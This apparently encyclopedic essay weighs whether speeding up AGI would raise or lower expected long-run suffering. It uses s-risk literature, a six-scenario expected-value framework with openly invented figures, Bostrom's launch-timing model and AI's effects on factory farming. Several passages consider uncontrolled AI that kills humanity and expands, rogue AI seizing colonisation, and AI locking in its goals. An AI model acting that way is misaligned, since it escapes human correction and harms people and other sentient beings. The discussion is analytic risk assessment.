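# Whether faster AI development increases or decreases expected suffering in the long-run future

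## The question and its background

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at virtually all cognitive tasks. The public debate over how fast to build it is mostly about jobs, rivalry between states and the danger that AI could kill everyone. A smaller group of writers, concerned mainly with preventing suffering, asks whether expected suffering over all future time would rise or fall if AGI arrived some years earlier.

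Acceleration means bringing forward the date on which anyone first builds AGI, and delay means pushing it back. Either could result from many things, such as a surge of investment, a treaty, a war or an unforeseen research result. In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put off training its next model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A step like that moves the date only if competitors do not make up the lost progress.

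### The terms of the question

People use "AGI" loosely. In September 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman announced the company's newest model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", while researchers warned that month that AGI could come in as few as three years (Cyprus Mail, *Ten days that changed the course of AI*, 2026). By the stricter definition above, AGI has not arrived, and its arrival can still be sped up or delayed.

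Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good explained how it might come about. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design even better machines. If Good was right, speeding up or delaying AGI by some years would probably also speed up or delay superintelligence and whatever it makes possible.

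Nobody knows which future will follow, so the comparison has to run over all the possible ones. Expected suffering is the suffering in each possible future multiplied by that future's probability, then added up:

E = p₁S₁ + p₂S₂ + … + pₙSₙ

Here p is the probability of a future, S is the suffering in it, and the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose there are only two possible futures, one with a probability of 99% and 10 units of suffering, and the other with a probability of 1% and 10,000 units. Expected suffering is then 9.9 + 100, or 109.9 units. The second future is very unlikely, but it accounts for more than nine tenths of the total.

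That arithmetic explains the attention this literature gives to s-risks, or suffering risks. The *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation devoted to the subject, gives the usual definition, "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". This means far more suffering than Earth has seen so far, so factory farming, which kills tens of billions of land animals a year, does not qualify. The Center sorts s-risks by cause. Incidental s-risks are by-products of large projects pursued for other reasons, agential s-risks come from beings who intend harm and have the means to do it, and natural s-risks arise without anyone's doing, as the suffering of wild animals does today. The Center concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, and it bases its case for working on them partly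 on how few people do.

Suffering on that scale would require a great many sufferers, and two developments could produce them. One is expansion, the large-scale use of matter and energy beyond Earth by humans or AI, first in the solar system and then around other stars. The other is the creation of digital minds, which run on computers and could suffer if they were conscious. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think that some future digital minds might be sentient or have some other claim to moral status. Theories of consciousness differ on whether a computer can feel anything, and any large estimate of future suffering depends heavily on the answer.

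### Suffering and the balance of happiness

Brian Tomasik, the essayist whose work started this discussion, uses "net suffering" to mean suffering caused minus suffering prevented. He does not count happiness in this total. An act that causes 1 unit of suffering, prevents 4 others, and destroys 10 units of happiness therefore prevents 3 units of net suffering, even though it lowers the balance of happiness over suffering by 7.

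A future can contain far more suffering than the present and still look good to someone who also counts happiness. Suppose the present contains 12 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and some future contains 5,000 units of happiness and 1,000 of suffering, a hundredfold increase in suffering. Two people can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the change is good. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally sees the balance rise from 2 to 4,000 and welcomes the change. Someone who gives each unit of suffering ten times the weight of a unit of happiness sees the balance fall from −88 to −5,000 and would rather things stayed as they are.

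Industrialisation is a roughly similar historical case. The Center on Long-Term Risk observes that it plausibly raised the average quality of human life but also led to factory farms in which billions of animals suffer.

A suffering-focused view is a moral view that gives preventing suffering, especially extreme suffering, priority over creating happiness. On milder versions, an act that adds suffering is acceptable only if it also produces a much greater amount of good. On stricter versions, such as some forms of negative utilitarianism, an act that does not increase extreme suffering is always preferable to one that does, however much good the latter would produce. A related principle, which philosophers call the Asymmetry, holds that creating a miserable being is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. Vinding (2020) defends this family of views in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*,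 including the claim that it is wrong to create happiness if doing so causes suffering.

People can ask whether acceleration raises expected suffering without holding any of these views. The question is about an amount, so people with different values could in principle agree on the answer, except in hard cases about what counts as suffering and how to compare its forms. They would still disagree about how to act on the answer. A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and suffering on one scale, might accept that earlier AGI means more suffering but favour it because it adds even more happiness.

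### From space colonisation to the AI pause

The discussion began when Tomasik (2011), prompted by a question from Rob Wiblin, asked in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* whether space colonisation would increase or reduce total suffering. Tomasik put the probability of an increase at about 70%. For each way colonisation might relieve suffering, Tomasik looked for a counterpart that would add to it. For instance, humans might rescue suffering animals on other planets, but they might also spread animals from Earth, the only planet known to have any. Tomasik counted only suffering, and acknowledged in a footnote that happiness would plausibly increase too. Tomasik advised people who want to reduce suffering to bargain with supporters of colonisation for safeguards rather than oppose them, since the supporters would probably win anyway.

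The question of speed came up two years later, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). The essay takes its main idea from two researchers on AI risk, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who had urged that work that reduces risk should advance ahead of work that increases it. Tomasik proposed replacing "risk" with "suffering". He worried that powerful tools, especially AI, might arrive before society had worked out how to use them well, and suggested as a rule of thumb that advancing technology "may be net negative". But the essay also lists faster technology and faster economic growth among the areas where it is still unclear whether the effect is to increase or decrease suffering.

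In 2014, Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* took up the question for AI specifically. Tomasik reported finding no earlier detailed analysis of how people concerned mainly with suffering should approach AI. The long, tentative essay mentions speed almost in passing, suggesting that slower progress toward AGI seemed likely to be "on balance beneficial". Tomasik nevertheless advised against lobbying to slow developers down, at least in the short term, because they were the allies that safety work needed most. The problem also looked remote at the time, and Tomasik's rough guess was that human-level AGI was about ninety years away.

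An academic paper followed, *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, in which Sotala and Gloor (2017) argued that discussion of superintelligence had treated catastrophe mainly as human extinction and should also consider s-risks. As the title implies, superintelligence might cause such suffering or prevent it.

Most people who argued about the speed of AI over the following years focused on extinction. *We're not ready*, written during the 2023 debate over whether to pause AI development, professes a strong default belief that scientific and technological progress is good, but makes an exception for AI because it could transform the world with unprecedented speed. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the usual reasoning in order to dispute it on utilitarian grounds. According to this reasoning, an existential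 catastrophe would destroy nearly all the value of the future, while faster progress would only bring a mature civilisation forward by a short time, so even a small reduction in the risk is worth far more than the years gained. Delay is therefore right, because it reduces the risk by giving researchers more time to make AI safe.

This reasoning does not apply directly to suffering. Its first step treats the loss of the future as the great harm, but that loss would also prevent any suffering the future would have contained, which may be a great deal. Human extinction would not necessarily prevent this suffering, since an AI that had killed everyone could go on to build, compute and expand, and might create minds that suffer in the process.

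The dispute became front-page news in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI called for slower development, according to the Cyprus Mail. The estimates being quoted were probabilities of death. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the odds that AI will kill all humans within a decade above 10%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Both estimates appear in The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gave about a 50% chance that "we all die". Opponents of a pause often argued in terms of death too. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, held that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, because "if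 no one builds it, everyone dies". President Trump called the warnings a hoax and pointed to competition with China.

None of those percentages is an estimate of suffering. This is part of Vinding's (2024) criticism, in *Thoughts on AI pause*, of a debate limited to two outcomes, doom or no doom. *The case for suffering-focused AI governance* likewise lists the topics that work on AI policy has covered, including security, economic disruption, fairness and existential risk, and treats suffering as a separate issue that needs its own attention.

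### What decides the answer

The answer depends mostly on four factors. The first is the suffering that already exists on Earth, among people and far greater numbers of animals, which AGI could help to end or could make worse. The second is expansion beyond Earth, which might multiply the number of beings able to suffer. The date of AGI may affect whether and when that expansion begins. The third is who or what controls AI, since people and machines might cause different kinds and amounts of suffering. The fourth is the state of human values and rivalries when AGI arrives, because those values may become permanent and those rivalries may turn into conflicts between very powerful systems.

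Human-controlled AI is advanced AI that keeps doing what some group of people wants. Uncontrolled AI pursues its own aims, which people can no longer correct. Tomasik preferred "controlled" to the more common "friendly" or "aligned" because it doesn't imply approval. AI that faithfully serves evil people is also controlled AI. Lock-in is the point after which the values that govern the future can hardly change. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that AI makes lock-in a more serious prospect than it was under any past empire, because an AI that judges every plan by its present goals has a strong reason to ensure that its later versions and successors keep those goals.

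Writers concerned with suffering lean in different directions on faster AI development. In 2014, Tomasik was inclined to think that faster is worse, mainly because it leaves less time for reflection and cooperation. None of the writers on suffering named so far argues outright that faster is better, but they supply some premises for that view. One is that AI could reduce suffering substantially. Another, granted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2013 essay, is that present conditions are fairly good and might deteriorate during a long wait, for instance through a new cold war.

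Others think it is unknown whether faster AI development would increase or decrease suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering writes in *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* that slowing or pausing development is a popular idea that "raises difficult questions", but it does not take a side. Vinding considers it highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would do good overall by the standards of virtually every impartial value system, including those that don't put suffering first.

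## How possible futures are compared

These positions are hard to compare in words alone, because one person may be thinking of farms and hospitals in the 2040s and another of computers around distant stars a million years from now. Calculating expected suffering allows both to be compared on one scale, but someone must first list the possible futures and estimate how acceleration would change the probability of each and the amount of suffering in it.

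### The scenarios

The scenarios on the list have to exclude one another, or someone will count the same future twice. Together they also have to cover every possibility, so that their probabilities sum to 1. Six are enough for this question:

- Nobody ever builds AGI, and people carry on without it.
- People control AGI, and civilisation stays on Earth.
- People control AGI, and civilisation expands.
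- AI is uncontrolled and stays on Earth.
- AI is uncontrolled and expands.
- People die out, no advanced AI survives them, and nothing expands.

Some futures could fit more than one category, so the comparison needs rules for placing them. A future in which nuclear war kills everyone before AGI is built counts as extinction, because the scenario without AGI requires survivors. A future in which an AI kills everyone and keeps running its factories on Earth counts as uncontrolled AI rather than extinction. People might also control AI for a century and then lose control of it, so the rules must specify when to judge who is in charge. Lock-in is a sensible choice, since the values in force at that point shape what comes after.

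No list of possible futures is complete. Tomasik discusses an example from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI weighs possible universes by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate each one. That AI gives zero probability to any universe that no program could generate, without ever having considered whether one might exist. People who leave a future off their list make the same mistake. They can add an entry for "anything else", but then they have to guess how much suffering there is in futures they can't describe.

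The S for each scenario is a total over all beings and all future time, including ordinary suffering. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, calls it trivial that settling space would increase suffering, because it would greatly increase the number of beings who can suffer and hardly any life is free of suffering. Gottlieb therefore reserves the term "suffering catastrophe" for futures in which lives are, on the whole, vastly worse than they would otherwise have been. S has no such threshold, so it also counts the toothaches and bereavements of people who are otherwise contented.

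### Timing and probability

Let p and S be the probability and the suffering of a scenario if AGI arrives when it otherwise would, and p′ and S′ the same quantities if it arrives earlier. The sign Σ means adding up over all the scenarios. Acceleration then changes expected suffering by

Σ p(S′ − S) + Σ (p′ − p)S′

The sum on the left is the timing effect. It keeps each scenario's probability fixed and measures how the suffering within that scenario changes because its events happen earlier. The sum on the right is the probability effect, which arises because acceleration makes some scenarios more likely and others less likely.

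The two effects add up exactly to the change in expected suffering. When the brackets are multiplied out, the pS′ terms cancel, which leaves Σ p′S′ − Σ pS, the new expected suffering minus the old. Using p′ in the timing effect and S in the probability effect would give the same total, but would shift Σ (p′ − p)(S′ − S) from the probability effect to the timing effect. This amount is usually small because it multiplies one small change by another.

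Because the probabilities of all scenarios sum to 1, making one scenario more likely must make others less likely. Suppose acceleration makes expansion by uncontrolled AI one percentage point more likely, and that this scenario contains 1,100 units of suffering. If that percentage point comes from extinction without expansion, which contains no suffering, expected suffering rises by 11 units. If it comes from human-controlled expansion, which contains 1,000 units, expected suffering rises by only 1 unit. Estimating the effect of acceleration therefore requires knowing which scenarios become less likely, as well as how much suffering uncontrolled AI would cause.

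*The standard case for delaying AI* applies the same reasoning to value in general. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would end civilisation, whereas AIs that replaced humanity might build their own. If their civilisation were about as valuable as a human one, shifting probability from one to the other would barely change the value of the long-run future. A critic replied that the post gave no evidence for this equality, and its author answered that both possibilities were plausible and that the right response was to suspend judgment. Suspending judgment helps less than it seems to when estimating expected suffering, because the shift in probability drops out of the sum only if the evidence is perfectly balanced and the expected difference between the two civilisations is therefore zero. Even a slight expected difference would be multiplied by the size of a civilisation spread across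 many stars.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Earth has 1 unit of suffering a year until AGI arrives and ends all of it. AGI arrives in year 30 without acceleration and in year 20 with it. Civilisation then has a 50% chance of staying on Earth, with no more suffering, and a 50% chance of expanding, which causes 10¹⁰ (ten billion) units of suffering over its whole history. On the rough assumption that each year of delay puts one part in 10¹⁰ of the reachable universe permanently out of reach, expanding ten years sooner increases that total by one part in 10⁹, or 10 units.

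| Future | Probability | Suffering if AGI comes in year 30 | Suffering if AGI comes in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisation stays on Earth | 0.5 | 30 | 20 |
| Civilisation expands | 0.5 | 10,000,000,030 | 10,000,000,030 |

Acceleration prevents 10 units of suffering on Earth in both futures, but in the expanding future it also adds 10 units in space, which cancels the reduction. The timing effect is therefore an expected reduction of 5 units, and acceleration looks mildly good.

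If acceleration also makes expansion slightly more likely, the benefit could disappear. The expanding future contains about 10¹⁰ more units than the Earth-bound one, so raising its probability by one in two billion, from 0.5 to 0.5000000005, would add 5 expected units and cancel the benefit. With any larger rise, acceleration would increase expected suffering. A rise of one in a million would add 10,000 units, two thousand times the original reduction.

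If expansion is impossible, acceleration prevents the full 10 units of suffering, with no offsetting increase. A larger expanding future also changes the result. If that future contains S units of suffering, the timing effect is −10 + (0.5 × 10⁻⁹ × S), and acceleration breaks even if it changes the probability of expansion by about 10/S − 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

| Suffering in the expanding future | Timing effect | Break-even change in the probability of expansion |
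|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | about −10 | about +10⁻⁵ |
| 10¹⁰ | −5 | +5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 × 10¹⁰ | 0 | 0 |
| 10¹² | +490 | −4.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10¹⁵ | +499,990 | about −5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Doubling the suffering in the expanding future cancels the timing effect. If the suffering is more than doubled, acceleration increases total suffering even when it doesn't change the probability of any future. Acceleration can then reduce suffering overall only by making expansion less likely. A tiny reduction in that probability is enough, because starting a very large future ten years earlier does only as much harm as raising its probability by one in two billion.

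A small change in how much suffering expansion causes has a similar effect. This example again uses 10¹⁰ units, but holds the probability of expansion at exactly 50%. People who reach AGI sooner might be slightly less prepared and run their expanding civilisation slightly more cruelly. If this raises its suffering by one part in a billion, it cancels the saving of 5 units. If it raises it by one part in a million, acceleration adds almost 5,000 units. If people instead reduce its suffering by one part in a million, acceleration prevents about 5,000 units.

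The example also assumes that AGI ends all suffering on Earth, which favors the case for earlier AGI. If AGI ended only a tenth of it, arriving ten years earlier would prevent 1 unit of suffering on Earth, compared with the 5 expected units added in space. In this example, earlier arrival reduces expected suffering only if AGI ends more than half of the suffering on Earth.

### How the set-up can decide the answer

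The example treats expansion as a single scenario, which can hide the most important change. Suppose expansion comes in two equally likely kinds, a careful one with 5 billion units of suffering and a careless one with 15 billion. The average is still 10 billion, and the timing effect is still −5. Now suppose acceleration leaves the total probability of expansion unchanged but shifts a one-in-a-million probability from the careful kind to the careless kind. This shift raises expected suffering by 10,000 units. An analyst who used the single scenario would put the probability effect at zero and report a small decrease in expected suffering, unless they also raised their average for expansion.

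The usual division into extinction and utopia is even coarser. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) objects that futures in which humans die out could differ tremendously in how much suffering they contain. Human extinction can occur in three of the six scenarios listed above, and in two of those three an AI is still running.

Other writers divide the future according to what they want to find out. To work out what people who care about all sentient beings should work on, Dickens (2026), in *Sentient Welfare Across Three Futures*, sorts futures by whether superintelligence is far off and, if it is near, whether developers are on track to align it. If it is far off, there is time for slow work such as moral philosophy and traditional animal advocacy. The division suits that purpose but is awkward for measuring the effect of acceleration, because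 bringing AGI forward changes which category the world belongs to, and the categories don't specify whether anything expands into space. Gottlieb compares plans for settling space and groups destinations by travel time into Mars, the rest of the solar system and other stars. Colonies that are harder to reach are harder to govern. Gottlieb borrows an estimate, based on the reach of past empires, that a government could extend about six light-months from its centre. That range includes Mars but not the nearest star, which is 4.2 light-years away. If the lack of a common government leads to cruelty or war, a single average for "expansion" hides an important difference between settling Mars and settling other stars.

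Leaving a scenario out of the comparison gives it a probability of zero. *The future will be weirder than that* argues that only two futures are plausible: either AI progress slows down, or superintelligence makes the world radically strange. It rules out a middle scenario in which AI transforms society but factory farming persists. If this is right, it supports one part of the worked example, because advanced AI would at least end the farms as they now exist. But anyone who wrongly drops the middle scenario will overstate how much suffering earlier AGI would prevent.

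#### When the counting stops

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord represents humanity's future as a curve showing how much value there is at each moment. He measures the value of changing the future as the area between the old curve and the new one. The vertical axis can also represent suffering. If acceleration makes everything happen ten years sooner, the whole curve shifts ten years to the left, which Ord calls an advancement. In a speed-up, later events also follow one another faster, while gains and enhancements change the height of the curve.

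The effect of an advancement on total suffering depends on whether civilisation ends at a fixed date or at a fixed stage of its development. Suppose there is 1 unit of suffering a year now, there will be 100 units a year at the end, and an advancement brings all later development forward by ten years. If the end has a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out, the advancement removes ten years of present conditions and adds ten years of late conditions, which takes away 10 units of suffering and adds 1,000. If civilisation ends at a fixed stage, perhaps by inventing something that destroys it, the end also comes ten years sooner, so no late years are added and suffering falls by 10 units.

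Ord (2024) argues in *On the value of advancing progress* that the decisive question about progress in general is whether advancing it would also bring forward the end of civilisation. Ord notes that civilisation might die of accumulated bureaucracy or decadence, run out of resources or meet a sudden catastrophe, and nobody knows which of these ends would come sooner if progress did. Ord concludes that this uncertainty undermines the standard case for advancing progress. An earlier end is bad for people who expect the future to be good, but for someone who counts only suffering, acceleration reduces the total if it brings the end forward.

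People also have to decide how far ahead to count. Gottlieb cites an estimate that humanity would last about another 87,000 years if only natural disasters threatened it. At 10 billion people per century, that makes fewer than 10¹³ future people. Gottlieb also gives a calculation that assumes a 1% chance of lasting the billion years for which Earth will stay habitable. At the same rate, that chance alone makes 10¹⁵ people in expectation, over a hundred times as many. In the worked example, someone who stopped counting after a century would probably miss most of the suffering in space and credit acceleration with nearly the full 10 units.

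#### Whose suffering counts, and how much

Gottlieb holds that a being can be better or worse off only if it is capable of consciousness, but allows that further traits, such as a concept of oneself or memory of past events, might affect how much its welfare matters. These weights can dominate a comparison of futures. *Welfare biology and AI* (2026) estimates that roughly 10²² invertebrates, mostly nematode worms and arthropods, are alive at any time. If each one's suffering counted a trillionth as much as a human's, together they would still count as much as 10 billion people. It is hard to justify choosing a trillionth over a billionth or zero, yet the choice determines whether humans account for most of Earth's suffering or almost none of it.

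The uncertainty about digital minds is even greater. *Welfare biology and AI* describes a hypothetical superintelligence that uses the sun's entire energy output to simulate the last 500 million years of animal evolution, neuron by neuron, to learn what kinds of civilisation tend to emerge. One run would take about three weeks. A careful scientist might want a million runs, because evolution depends so much on chance. Those would take about 50,000 years and contain as much animal experience as 500 trillion years of life on Earth. This is the high estimate. If the superintelligence needed to simulate only a few thousand minds in detail and could fake the rest, the amount of experience would be closer to that of Earth's present biosphere, or less. If simulated neurons feel nothing, the amount would be zero.

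These judgments can change both sides of the comparison. In the worked example, suppose that counting small animals makes present suffering on Earth a hundred times greater and that AGI still ends all of it. Acceleration then prevents 1,000 units of suffering on Earth, and the chance of expansion must rise by about one in ten million, rather than one in two billion, to cancel this benefit. If the expanding future contains small minds in the same proportion, its suffering also grows a hundredfold, and the break-even point returns to one in two billion.

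#### Averages and rare disasters

The figure of 10¹⁰ units for expansion is an average, and it might not describe any likely future. Suppose that 999 out of every 1,000 expanding civilisations cause a million units of suffering each, and that the remaining one causes 10 trillion. The average is then about 10 billion units, although nearly every expanding civilisation causes about a ten-thousandth of that. The effect of earlier AGI on expected suffering therefore depends mainly on how much it changes the odds of the rare disaster, rather than on whether it makes a typical expanding future better or worse. In this version of the example, raising the chance that an expanding civilisation becomes the terrible kind by one in a trillion would be enough to cancel the saving of 5 units.

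#### What would have happened instead

Acceleration should be compared with slower AI development, because keeping the world as it is now is not an available option. The worked example compares AGI arriving in year 20 with AGI arriving in year 30. Gottlieb does use a status quo, but it is a reference level of risk in a world without space settlement, and that world would still change in other ways.

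Human extinction does not guarantee zero future suffering, even if no AI survives it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) point out in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that an extraterrestrial civilisation, or one descended from other animals, might colonise space instead, and that this might be worse than human colonisation. Tomasik illustrates the alien case with invented numbers. Suppose that colonisation guided by human values would cause 0.5 units of suffering and colonisation by aliens 1 unit. If humanity does not colonise space and the probability that aliens colonise the region instead is P, the expected suffering is P units. Colonisation guided by human values therefore reduces expected suffering if P is above 50%.

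But colonists from Earth might not have humane values. Tomasik therefore adds a 50% chance that competition or a rogue AI takes over the process and makes it as bad as the alien version. Expected suffering from Earth's colonisation rises to (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.5), or 0.75 units, so aliens have to be more than 75% likely for it to reduce expected suffering. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident, though he mentions an argument that the probability is quite high.

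The threshold changes with the assumptions. In a further version, Tomasik lets rogue AI cause a different amount of suffering than aliens do, and assumes that aliens are as likely as humans to lose control of their AI. The threshold drops back to 50% if rogue AI causes no suffering, and rises to 95% if rogue AI causes 9 units. Tomasik gives this sensitivity as a main reason for remaining unsure whether colonisation from Earth would increase or decrease suffering.

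### Made-up numbers

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, but multiplying them can still help identify the assumptions an argument depends on. Gottlieb makes a similar case for his framework, which is neutral on whether to colonise space, arguing that it helps people find the moral and factual questions that would settle the matter. In the worked example, someone who favours acceleration because it would end suffering on Earth sooner has to believe one of three things: that there will be no large expanding future, that acceleration will not make one even slightly more likely or more cruel, or that acceleration will make one less likely or less cruel.

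Numerical estimates also let readers check how different assumptions would change the conclusion. *Guys I might be an e/acc* estimates how many deaths would result from a pause in AI development. Under its assumptions, a pause would halve the chance of human extinction from 10% to 5% but lead to 200 million more expected deaths overall, because about 600 million more people would die of other causes while waiting for AGI. With 8 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk represents 80 million expected deaths. If the pause cut the risk to 2.5% instead of 5%, expected deaths would be about the same with or without it. The calculation counts deaths rather than suffering, and only among people alive today.

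Invented inputs make a result look more precise than it is. When comparing the suffering that human-controlled and uncontrolled AI might cause, Tomasik calls his figures "made-up", warns of "huge error bars" and adds that some consideration he has not mentioned might outweigh all the others. Readers tend to remember the figures and forget the warning, and they could misuse the worked example in the same way. Its answer changes sign when a probability changes in the tenth decimal place, and nobody can estimate the chance of space colonisation to even one decimal place with much confidence. The example is therefore not evidence that acceleration reduces suffering by 5 units, or that it reduces suffering at all.

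Still, some conclusions hold even when the inputs change greatly. Whether the expanding future contains a million units of suffering or 10¹⁵, a change of about one in 100,000 in its probability is enough to outweigh the entire effect of ten years of earlier arrival by itself. This result would not hold if that future were much smaller, or if it were very improbable and almost completely independent of when AGI arrives. The result suggests focusing on how acceleration changes the probability of that future. It doesn't show whether acceleration raises or lowers that probability, and philosophers who write about cluelessness doubt that anyone can know.

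Varying the inputs can't test whether the structure of the sum is right. The sum relies on an invented list of scenarios and on the assumption that a single number can represent all the suffering in each one. Tomasik raises a more basic doubt while discussing how an AI might reason, which is that there may be so many possible hypotheses about how reality works that it is unclear whether probability theory applies to the full set.

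## Suffering if civilisation stays on Earth

If civilisation never leaves Earth, acceleration reduces suffering in the worked example, but only because the example assumes that AGI immediately ends all suffering here. Without that assumption, the effect depends on whether annual suffering is higher before AGI (B) or after it (A). If life on Earth ends at a fixed date, reaching AGI k years sooner changes total suffering by k × (A − B). A ten-year acceleration would therefore prevent five years' worth of suffering at the present rate if AGI halved annual suffering, and add ten years' worth if AGI doubled it.

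Whether A is smaller than B depends on how AGI affects about 8 billion people, tens of billions of farmed animals and roughly 10¹⁸ wild animals (excluding the smallest worms and mites).

### People

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) starts from those deaths and argues for building superintelligence fairly soon. He compares building it to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, which he thinks is a better comparison than the Russian roulette that opponents often invoke. The operation may kill the patient, but the disease will if nobody operates, and a more skilful surgeon might become available if the patient waits.

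The simplest version of the model supposes that people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence would hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years of life. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, a launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on how much life people stand to gain. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk falls to 33%, or 67% if life after the launch is also twice as good.

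People can also launch later, so Bostrom adds time to the model. Waiting lets safety researchers reduce the risk, but everyone has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying of something else during each year of waiting. If the risk shrinks by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months when the risk starts at 20%, 9.4 years when it starts at 50%, and 15.5 years when it starts at 95%. In all three cases, the launch comes when the risk has dropped to about 19%. Another year of work would then raise the chance of surviving the launch from 81% to 83%, which no longer makes up for the deaths during that year.

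The best launch date also depends on other variables. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tabulates their effects, again for a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth a year. Discounting later years of life by 3% a year lengthens the best wait from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it is best to launch immediately. If people also value each extra year less the more years they already expect, the best wait rises to 1.1 years. Medicine that slowed ageing without AGI would justify longer waits, because fewer people would die in the meantime.

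A more elaborate version separates the years before AGI exists from a pause between building it and deploying it. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after researchers have the real system to work with. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20%. If people could choose both dates, the best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to build AGI immediately and then pause for about sixteen months. AGI would still be deployed 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

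All of this counts only people alive now. Bostrom sets aside future generations and digital minds, and mentions animals only in passing, when discussing the suffering that exists today. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom finds this restriction alarming in a writer known for stressing the far future. Haggstrom also objects that the model measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want, and that Bostrom never asks whether they would consent to the gamble. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he would not defend the restriction to people alive now as correct, or as the view he would endorse all things considered.

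#### Counting suffering instead of good years

Bostrom gives every year of life a positive value, so a longer life always counts as a gain. If only suffering is counted, an extra year adds to the total or leaves it unchanged. Someone who lives 1,400 years instead of 40 will suffer more over a lifetime unless suffering per year falls to a thirty-fifth of its current level or less.

That calculation is for one person, and the world's total suffering can fall even when each person's lifetime suffering rises. Suppose AGI removes 90% of the suffering in an average year of human life. A person who lives 1,400 such years suffers three and a half times as much as one who lives 40 ordinary years. But if the population stays at 8 billion, the world's annual human suffering falls by 90%, because the long-lived take the place of people who would otherwise have been born. The world's total is the relevant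 figure, because expected suffering includes everyone who might be born. If AGI arrived ten years earlier, it would then prevent as much human suffering as now occurs in nine years. The population would have to grow to 80 billion to cancel this benefit.

If an AI launch kills everyone, Bostrom's model and a simple sum of human suffering both give a score of zero from then on. Zero is the worst possible score in the model but the best possible in the sum, so a higher risk of catastrophe is a reason to delay under the model and a reason to hurry under the sum. This is a good reason not to use the sum as a guide to action. The sum is also incomplete because it leaves out any AI or animals that outlive humans.

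Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have the least to lose from launching AGI early, and that the old and the sick also have the least time to wait for a safer launch. This applies fairly well to suffering, because much human suffering falls on these same people. If AGI brought cures and wealth that reached them, each year of delay would harm them most. But new treatments usually have to pass clinical trials and then spread around the world, so the benefits might start some years after AGI arrives.

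### Farmed animals

Tomasik estimated on the website Reducing Suffering that there are about 24 billion farmed mammals and birds at any one time. The statistics he used are about a decade old, and chicken flocks have grown since. The estimate also excludes farmed fish and insects, and both types of farming are expanding quickly.

AI might end animal farming by helping companies produce cultivated meat. Producers take a small sample of cells from an animal and multiply them in steel tanks full of nutrients. *AI and cultivated meat* (Moulange and McAuliffe, 2026) reviews what AI had done for these companies by April 2026 and what it might do over the next five years if AGI does not arrive. Much of the remaining work suits AI well, such as picking the most informative 100 experiments out of a possible 1,000. One company, Gourmey, uses a computer model of bird cells to test growing conditions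 without running each test in a laboratory. A shortage of shared data slows progress in the field. The shortage eased a little in 2025, when the Good Food Institute, a non-profit that promotes alternatives to meat, acquired one company's cow cell lines and opened them to researchers.

Moulange and McAuliffe found that AI could do much less about bans, wary customers and investors who have left. Conventional meat producers can use the same tools, and they have more data and money. Rethink Priorities, the research group behind the review, therefore calls the net effect on conventional meat ambiguous.

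AGI would be far more capable than these tools, but it would also make animal farming cheaper. *AI probably won’t make factory farms obsolete* describes an economy in which robots build and run everything, so both farmed and cultivated meat cost little more than the corn and soy used to produce them. Cultivated beef might be cheaper than beef from cattle, because cattle use so much of their feed to grow bones and stay alive. Shrimp need less than two kilograms of feed to gain a kilogram, so cultivated shrimp may never be cheaper than farmed shrimp. The author argues that consumers in this economy would be rich enough to ignore small price differences and eat whichever kind they preferred, and sees little evidence that they would prefer cultivated meat.

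The author guesses that there is an 80% chance that AI makes cultivated meat possible and, if it does, a 40% chance that this meat, or another kind made without living animals, supplies most of the market. Together these give a 32% chance that AI makes factory farms obsolete. The author wrote the post in reply to a blogger whose figures were 80% and 70%, which give 56%.

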